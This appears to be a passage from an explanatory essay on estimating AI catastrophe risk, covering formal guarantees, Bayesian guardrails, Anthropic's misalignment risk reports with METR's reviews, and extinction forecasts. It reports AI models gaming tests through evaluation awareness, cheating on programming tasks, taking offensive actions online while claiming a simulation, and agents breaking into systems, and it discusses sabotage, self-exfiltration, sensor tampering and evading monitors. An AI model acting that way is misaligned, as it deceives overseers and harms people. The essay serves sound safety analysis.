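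Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a neural network that nobody can interpret, causal models that human experts have audited, or an abstraction proved faithful to the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count a guarantee as strong only if the verifier can at least quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered.

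In Ord's formula, a guarantee of this kind gives a reliable value for P(X | A), which may even be zero. It leaves the flawed-argument part alone. Dalrymple and colleagues include a small calculation of their own about this. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

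(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is about 90%. The true probability may be much higher, because the formula counts every model error as a safety failure. But even a flawless proof about a fairly good model can leave the guarantee 10 percentage points short of certainty.

### The Bayesian guardrail

One response is to use many theories of the world at once instead of relying on a single model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that does this and checks each action before the AI takes it. This applies probable safety to individual actions instead of to the whole system.

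The guardrail starts with a list of theories and gives each an initial weight, called its prior. As observations come in, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Theories that predict well gain weight. When the AI proposes an action, every theory supplies a probability of harm. In this invented example, the guardrail must block any action with more than a 5% chance of harm:

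| Theory | Weight after the evidence | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% |
| 4 | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average is about 2.8%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, which would be a bad mistake if theory 3 is true.

The cautious version uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked theories. If α is 5%, theory 3 stays in because it has 9 parts out of 99, and theory 4 drops out because it has 1 part out of 100. The highest remaining estimate is 20%, so the guardrail blocks the action. If α is 10%, theory 3 drops out too, the highest estimate is 0.2%, and the action goes ahead. If α is 1%, theory 4 stays in and the highest estimate is 90%.

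Let *w* be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the chance of error that the developer will tolerate. By the main theorem, if α is less than δ × *w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at all times.

The proof relies on the true theory having produced the observations, which means other theories can rarely predict them much better. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ × *w* is at most δ. As long as its weight stays above that level, the true theory remains on the plausible list, so the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

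This result holds even if conditions change over time. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a source that never changes. With enough data, the guardrail can use only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that a computer can work out the weights, and that the observations include reliable information about harm. The limit applies to each action separately, so the risk still builds up over a long task.

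### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten options had ten yes-or-no features. An option's payoff was the number of its features on a hidden list, plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all theories had the same prior probability.

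If a payoff exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the run ended. The most profitable options were therefore the most dangerous, as they might be for a company whose profits conflict with safety. A run lasted up to 25 choices, and the researchers averaged the results of 10,000 runs for each setting.

For comparison, one guardrail used the true theory, which would normally be unknown, and another used the weighted average. The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

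That is a modest result for such favourable conditions. The true theory was certain to be among the 1,024, and a computer could calculate every weight exactly. For a 5% chance of error, the theorem would require α to be below about 1 in 20,000, well within the range where the guardrail allows very little. The experiment is consistent with the theorem but gives no evidence yet that a guardrail can keep the guarantee and still let an agent do useful work.

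Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among six open problems. Others are how to calculate the weights for realistic theories, how to find the most worrying plausible theory quickly, and how to turn a rule in ordinary language into a statement that can be given a probability. They would use neural networks to estimate the weights. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio sees this as an advantage because more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the correct values, whereas in most disaster scenarios more powerful AI makes things worse.

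A neural network that estimates danger can also be fooled. An agent that has learned to get its proposals approved may find actions whose danger the network underestimates, just as a persistent user can find a wording that gets a harmful answer from a chatbot.

### Objections to the guarantees

The most basic objection is that the true theory may be missing from the list of theories used to compute the bound. Suppose a guardrail limits each action to a one-in-a-million chance of harm, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the true theory is missing, in which case the action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm. That possibility alone adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm, ten times the limit. Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent observations, probability would shift to the listed theories closest to the truth. That helps with everyday predictions, but a theory can match years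 of ordinary data and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about whether it is correct, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can list everything they might plausibly do, and the AI must be safe in every case. They also argue that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least opens those beliefs to criticism.

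They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans against humanity would need an accurate understanding of the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is insufficient because the knowledge might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, and an AI could do serious damage by accident without understanding much.

Harm is also hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on the reader's health, finances and intentions. A developer can substitute something measurable, such as hospital admissions, but a capable system may then reduce admissions in ways that leave people worse off. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define, but answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need to specify good behaviour. They suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as building a login system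 that nobody can enter without the right credentials. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail keep several interpretations of a rule, weighted as it weights other theories, so that it does not rely on a single interpretation that may be wrong.

Even a good definition of harm needs an accurate record of when harm occurs. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm, and another predicts only what the sensors record as harm. Their predictions are identical until someone or something tampers with the sensors, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. After the tampering, the data fit the second theory better, although it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues propose to keep treating both theories as plausible and to count tampering itself as a harm, so that the guardrail blocks the first attempt. This works only if the guardrail recognises the attempt as tampering.

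Even if a program is proven safe, the machine that runs it may not behave as the proof assumes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending verification to the chips and sensors, and monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong. If the monitor finds any, a simpler backup would take over. They would also approve a system for only a limited period at a time, which leaves fewer future steps to verify. These sensible precautions provide defence in depth in case the proof's assumptions fail.

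### The UK programme changes course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann, who succeeded David Dalrymple, its first director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that governments and companies would then agree to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

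In November 2025 the programme cancelled the next phase of its machine-learning work, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he had expected to fund none of the applicants, because ordinary frontier models would probably soon acquire many of the skills the programme had planned to train. ARIA moved £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs, and dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

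In a plan from May 2026, Ammann says timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely and shifts the focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The programme ends in late 2027.

None of this shows that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. The programme dropped the expectation that developers would wait for guarantees and shifted to problems where someone can already write down what "safe" means.

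### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, gave a much larger demonstration. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to require years of expert effort.

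OSS-Fuzz tests software by feeding it vast numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Such tests always miss some inputs, but a proof can cover every input up to a stated size.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes how Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it.

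This removes one of the strongest practical objections to guaranteed safe AI, that proofs take too much work. Machine checking nearly eliminates calculation errors, one of the three kinds of error in Ord's breakdown. Suppose an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken theory, a 1 in 100 chance of a bad model and a 1 in 100 chance of a calculation error. It then has about a 2.1% chance of being flawed. Perfect calculations would reduce that to 1.1%, and further proofs would not reduce it any more.

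Proof checkers can have bugs too. Rocq, formerly Coq, has averaged about one critical bug a year. Independent checkers help, as they did with the collider arguments. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean, another proof checker, in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. But if the specification is wrong, every version will accept the same useless proof.

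### From the specification to the world

Anthropic's guarantees apply only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. They cover programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors, in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. They also don't cover most of what a program is meant to do. For example, a decompression library that always returned an empty file would never crash and could be proved memory-safe.

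Failures outside the verified part can be serious. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic in a dispute over the matter, describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in another component it relied on. The critic says it is misleading to describe the bug as outside the library, since users got wrong results either way. Drawing on experience at a verification company, Bhargavan (2026) argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should state exactly what they have proved, against which specification, and what they assume without proof.

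FlashProve, another Anthropic project, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply, so that an outside evaluator can confirm that customers are getting the model it tested. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, and the team does not promise that all three agree. A person has to compare them. Even if they match, the proof only establishes which model wrote a reply, and the reply may still be harmful.

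As proofs become easier to produce, more of the human work goes into deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports this from a firm that verifies software. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions, which people had to read line by line, was harder than writing the proofs. Ammann's programme is developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases in specifications. AI can suggest such cases, but someone still has to decide whether the specification matches what people want.

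Safety requirements for ordinary software can often be stated precisely. Most people would endorse "This program never writes outside its own memory", for example. "This agent never causes serious harm" is much vaguer, and no one has a world model that could settle whether it is true. A developer might prove that the software confining an AI agent has no memory errors, which would rule out a whole class of escapes. But the agent could still persuade an employee by email to let it out, even though the proof was correct.

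## Anthropic's risk reports: from "very low" to "low"

Nobody can yet prove that an AI agent will never cause serious harm, so a developer that wants to use one has to judge the risk from other evidence. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports on the risks of its Claude models. It uses tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models to rate each kind of catastrophic risk in words, such as "very low", rather than numbers.

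The longest series of ratings is for misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend and would object to:

| Report | Main models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
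| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

Model 2 is an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Four reports in ten months

The first report was a practice run for duties that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model acting on its own might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with safety research could distort the results so that people trust a more dangerous successor. An internal team reviewed the pilot, and so did METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic (2025) published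 the report on 28 October but relied largely on information up to 20 August, more than two months earlier.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, makes four main claims:

- Anthropic's current training methods are fairly unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the tests.
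- Opus 4.6 is not good enough at hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while Anthropic monitors it.

The first claim relies partly on Opus 4.6 being similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without seeing warning signs. Anthropic considered its case weaker against dangerous goals that appear only in certain situations, since testers may never try those situations.

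The argument from resemblance was somewhat weaker by April. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Mythos Preview, which was a much larger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been over theirs. Anthropic therefore gave less weight to its experience with older models.

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model, but rated it riskier than the others because it was more capable and worked more independently. A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds. If a new model is half as likely to make an attempt but three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by half. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors created significant risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

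### What "very low" means

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk seem to have no strict definitions. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, so nobody can check the rating against a numerical limit such as one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years.

Anthropic has not always used the words consistently either. The summary table in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers four kinds of catastrophic risk as of February, rates the risk from automated research as "very low", but in the body of the report the company says its argument is sufficient to consider this risk "low".

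The definition of misalignment risk has also changed. In February Anthropic considered contributions to "catastrophic" outcomes, including honest mistakes a model might make when the stakes were high. In April it considered "significantly harmful" outcomes and excluded honest mistakes, which the August report also excludes. Including more outcomes should raise the rating and excluding mistakes should lower it, so the four ratings do not measure quite the same thing.

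The reports are more precise about the size of the harm. Anthropic prioritizes cases in which a model greatly increases the chance of a later disaster, for example by raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. If that likelihood were 4%, a model that raised it to 6% would qualify. The rating therefore describes the chance that a model will greatly raise the chance of a disaster, and nobody could confirm such an increase by counting disasters.

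### The August argument, step by step

The 186-page August report covers the period up to 15 July. It defines risk as the total catastrophic harm that Anthropic expects misaligned computations to cause despite safeguards. This is close to the expected loss in the usual formula.

A computation inside the model is misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The computation need not be visible from outside, so scheming counts even if the model doesn't write down its reasoning.

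Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds:

- Known misalignment is any kind that the company has reason to think exists, such as a model's willingness to get around restrictions to finish a difficult task.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect behaviour across a wide range of inputs, but nobody has noticed it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions so narrow that training and testing could miss it.

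For each kind, let *p* be the probability that it occurs, *h* the harm to expect if it does, and *u* the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The risk is then

R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

Anthropic puts words in place of the numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
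| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

Anthropic can measure only a few of these terms directly. It can count how often known misbehaviour occurs in its tests and logs, and it can test how often its monitors catch examples of it. But it has to judge the probability of a kind of misalignment that nobody has found, based on the record of earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave on purpose, and its opinion of how much its tests would miss. It also has to judge the harm, since no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind.

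Some of the figures behind the ratings also depend on subjective judgment. For the February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score each training task from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18, but Anthropic said it had no satisfactory definition to check the tasks against. METR learned that the scoring had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though Anthropic's staff did a basic check of those.

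### One uncertain factor

An invented example shows how much can depend on one of these judgements. None of the numbers comes from Anthropic. Let 100 units stand for the harm of a full catastrophe:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% | 100 | 40% | 0.04 |
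| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 5 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 0.10 |

If better measurement halves the harm from known misalignment, the total falls only from 0.10 to 0.095. If instead the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment, which nobody can measure, is 5% rather than 0.1%, the total rises to about 2.1, more than twenty times as high.

The factors also depend on one another. Much of the August argument assumes that Claude models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they can't deliberately get around oversight without leaving signs Anthropic would notice. If they had such capabilities, misalignment would be more likely to go unnoticed and monitors would prevent less of the harm. If the probability of pervasive misalignment in the example rose to 5% and the fraction of harm not prevented rose to 90%, the expected harm from pervasive misalignment alone would rise from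 0.04 to 4.5, more than a hundred times as much.

This is common-cause failure, as when one flood disables two reactor pumps. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Listing the factors separately can make the overall risk estimate seem to have several independent supports when it mostly has one.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs, 141,006 of them according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), an American congressman. In the letter, Casar's office says that the company reported three incidents and asks whether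 it can confirm that there were no others.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, attributes the rise mainly to an evaluation of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. When Anthropic published its own report, it had not yet examined the transcripts of an incident in that evaluation.

Although none of this showed that Claude had a lasting dangerous goal, it weakened the claim that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz makes this point forcefully, noting that the company found its own three incidents only after OpenAI's trouble prompted it to look.

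As with particle colliders, the chance that a safety argument is wrong can raise the expected harm even if the argument is probably right. In the invented example, suppose Anthropic is 90% confident that the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment is 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average probability is 0.59%, which raises the total expected harm from 0.10 to about 0.30. That justifies raising the rating without new evidence that the models have become worse.

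But readers cannot tell from a single word whether the danger has grown or the assessors have become less sure of it. The difference matters because further study might remove a doubt but would not make a dangerous model safe. In February Anthropic stated the level of risk and its uncertainty separately when it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Following Kaplan and Garrick's advice to report the spread of plausible values would do the same for misalignment.

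Mowshowitz found a simpler reason why the total risk could not be "very low". The three-part calculation covers only accidental misalignment. Anthropic separately rates the risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately, for example by planting harmful training data, as "low". The total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it was at least "low" even before allowing for uncertainty.

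The August report also corrected an earlier rating. In February Anthropic had called the risk of AI helping people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later discovered that a safeguard had been missing and retrospectively changed the rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The original rating had depended on a mistaken belief about which safeguards were running.

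### Evaluation awareness

Much of the evidence for low misalignment risk comes from tests that give a model a chance to misbehave. The results are less informative if the model can recognise the tests, an ability METR calls evaluation awareness.

Suppose testers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has dangerous goals, and a harmless model would pass their tests 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of dangerous goals to about 1 in 1,000. If a dangerous model recognises most of the tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at almost 1 in 100. More tests of the same kind would add little, because the same ability would let the model pass them all.

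Mowshowitz describes an unfinished Anthropic experiment that shows the effect directly. The researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated significantly less often when they presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and its reasoning often explained that the test called for not cheating. Before this training, presenting the tasks that way made no significant difference.

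Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests. That may be true of a typical model, but Mowshowitz objects that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, since such a model has the most to gain from behaving well under test. Monitoring a model during ordinary work helps, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested, but a capable model might learn which work is monitored.

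A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In one incident Anthropic found, Mythos 5 took harmful actions on the real internet while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the model had clear evidence to the contrary. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. A model's written belief that it is in a test is therefore a poor excuse for its behaviour, and may not reliably show what the model has worked out.

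### METR's reviews

METR has checked Anthropic's reasoning in more detail than any other outside organisation whose findings are public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the misalignment risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the four claims behind that rating:

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view | Strength of the reasoning |
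|---|---|---|
| Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agrees | Significant issues |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals | Agrees | Sufficient |
| The model could not hide such goals | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| The model is too limited to do ambitious harm under monitoring | Agrees | Significant issues |

METR's main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests. Its staff had also seen minor misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so they suspected there was more to find. They thought Anthropic focused too heavily on training by reward as the source of dangerous goals, since a model might also pick them up from the text it learns from.

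The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do, and relied mainly on a small staff survey. It had also tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but told METR privately that these experiments had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed flaws.

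METR added that it was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and it could not have existed before the release. A developer that needs it to justify a rating of "very low" has to take the risk of releasing the model before it can justify the rating.

METR was more critical of the February section on automated research, which covers the concern that AI might speed up science and technology so much that it upsets the balance of power between nations, or that people lose control of the AI itself. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace even its entry-level researchers. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence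 alone, and agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their estimates could have ranged from 0% to almost 50%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, which would be closer to "very low".

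Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, but one of the five never directly answered the question. The company did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but warned that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when talking to their employer. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level.

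A deeper problem was that Anthropic had asked about full automation. Progress might accelerate enormously if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results, even with people still choosing the research direction. The danger could therefore be close even if every employee truthfully said that the model could not replace a researcher.

By August Anthropic had a more informative measure, which tests whether a model can find the underlying causes of problems the company had already solved in its own work. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. An outsider can track these scores across reports and see how far they are from 85%, which was impossible with a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%".

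### Routes to disaster that nobody listed

Anthropic's calculation covers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might do deliberately poor safety research, or sabotage a particular piece of it. It might help future misaligned models by hiding weaknesses in code or by corrupting their training data. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic argues that the list is sufficient because it tried hard to think of other serious pathways and found none.

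Mowshowitz rejects this step. He considers the list useful but thinks that ruling out eight examples does not rule out everything else. Anthropic chose the pathways and then designed safeguards with them in mind, so its success against those pathways is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle an unlisted danger. Estimating that would require testing the safeguards on dangers their designers had not considered.

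He also thinks the pathways focus too much on a model that sets out to cause harm. In his view, most of the damage in the OpenAI case was a side effect of agents pursuing other aims. An agent that corrupts a training process while trying to raise its score can do as much harm as one that does so deliberately. Anthropic's definition of misalignment would cover some of these cases, but an argument about what a saboteur would need to do may not apply to them.

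METR, by contrast, had agreed in its review of Opus 4.6 that low risk across the eight pathways would indicate low risk overall. It made that judgement before the incidents of July 2026, which are a reason to give it less weight now. The opposing view, that low risk on each listed pathway does not indicate low risk overall, is much the same as Perrow's complaint about lists of reactor accidents.

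Mowshowitz has a related doubt about context-dependent misalignment, which Anthropic treats as less worrying than the pervasive kind because it would appear in fewer situations. But it might be triggered when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when the model has a great deal to gain. Tests would then rarely reveal misalignment that is common in the situations where it could do the most damage.

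### Reasoning that outsiders can attack

Mowshowitz finished the August report less reassured than he began, because he had expected stronger arguments. He is inclined to rate the risk "medium". Still, he is glad Anthropic publishes these reports, whose value he at first doubted, and he credits the company with revealing mistakes it did not have to disclose.

His criticisms show why publishing the reasoning is useful. If Anthropic had announced only that misalignment risk was low, he could have done little more than disagree. Because it set out eight claims, he could accept that covert capabilities are probably weak for now, reject the claim about pathways, and notice that the rating for deliberate misalignment made "very low" impossible. METR could likewise accept a conclusion while showing that the evidence for it was inadequate. Even a badly supported "very low" was easier for them to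 evaluate, because its reasons were published, than a probability of one in a million without reasons would have been.

Outside review still depends heavily on Anthropic. The company shares confidential material with METR, and the terms of the automated-research review allowed it to stop METR from publishing. Anthropic made no deletions and did not use this veto, but METR hopes to remove the veto from future agreements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which requires the reports, includes procedures for external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

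Anthropic also decides how to act on its own risk ratings. In February it judged that all its priority risks were low and that the benefits to society of its continued work outweighed the risks, because staying at the frontier let it do other useful things. Kaplan and Garrick would approve of weighing risks against benefits, but here the same company estimates both and gains from a favourable answer. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to state in advance which findings would make it act and what it would do. He notes that it has already reworded some of its risk thresholds, and he expects developers to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless.

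## Extinction probabilities and the limit of acceptable risk

Anthropic rates catastrophic risk in words, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, has given a number for the worst case. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he wrote on X in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, and that he thought the chance of this happening within the next decade was above 10%. People in the field call such a figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

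Other public estimates come from very different exercises. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also quotes them, along with a 2023 estimate by nine forecasters. Hanania reports a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives figures from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a new project in which AI systems make the forecasts.

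| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| The same superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 2.1% |
| Nine forecasters | AI kills most of humanity | By 2200 | 30.5% |
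| Surveyed AI researchers | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not stated | 10% |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | By 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% |

These estimates are hard to compare, partly because they describe different events. Extinction is one way AI could kill at least a tenth of humanity, so it cannot be more likely than that broader event, and the superforecasters considered it less than a fifth as likely. The survey's event differs from both, because people could survive "extreme disempowerment" but lose control of their future.

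The figures also cover different periods. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, but hardly anyone expects it to stay constant. Converting Hubinger's figure into one for 2100, or the tournament's figures into ones for the next decade, therefore requires a view on how the risk will change.

Writers often get the period wrong when they repeat a forecast. The L.A. Times quotes Hubinger's ten-year forecast correctly, but its summary of the article has AI wiping out humanity "this decade". Shendruk (2026) reproduces his post word for word in *Stop trusting the extinction math* but then gives the date as 2030. The Irish Times also says 2030 and credits the forecast to a "whistleblower", apparently confusing Hubinger with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that week with a warning of his own. Shortening the period from ten years to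 about four makes the implied yearly risk two and a half times as high.

A forecaster may also assume that people will take precautions they haven't taken yet. One reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expects engineers to deflect it, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, a low p(doom) is a poor argument against regulation if the forecaster assumed there would be regulation.

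Even people who answer the same question disagree widely. The middle half of estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12% among the tournament's AI experts and from 1% to 25% among the surveyed researchers. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

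The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In a preface to the October 2026 reissue of their essay, they clarify that they generally favour numerical forecasts, do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and object only to basing policy on forecasts of this kind. They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a proven record of good judgement, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

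Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't learn much from any of these about losing control of a machine more intelligent than we are.

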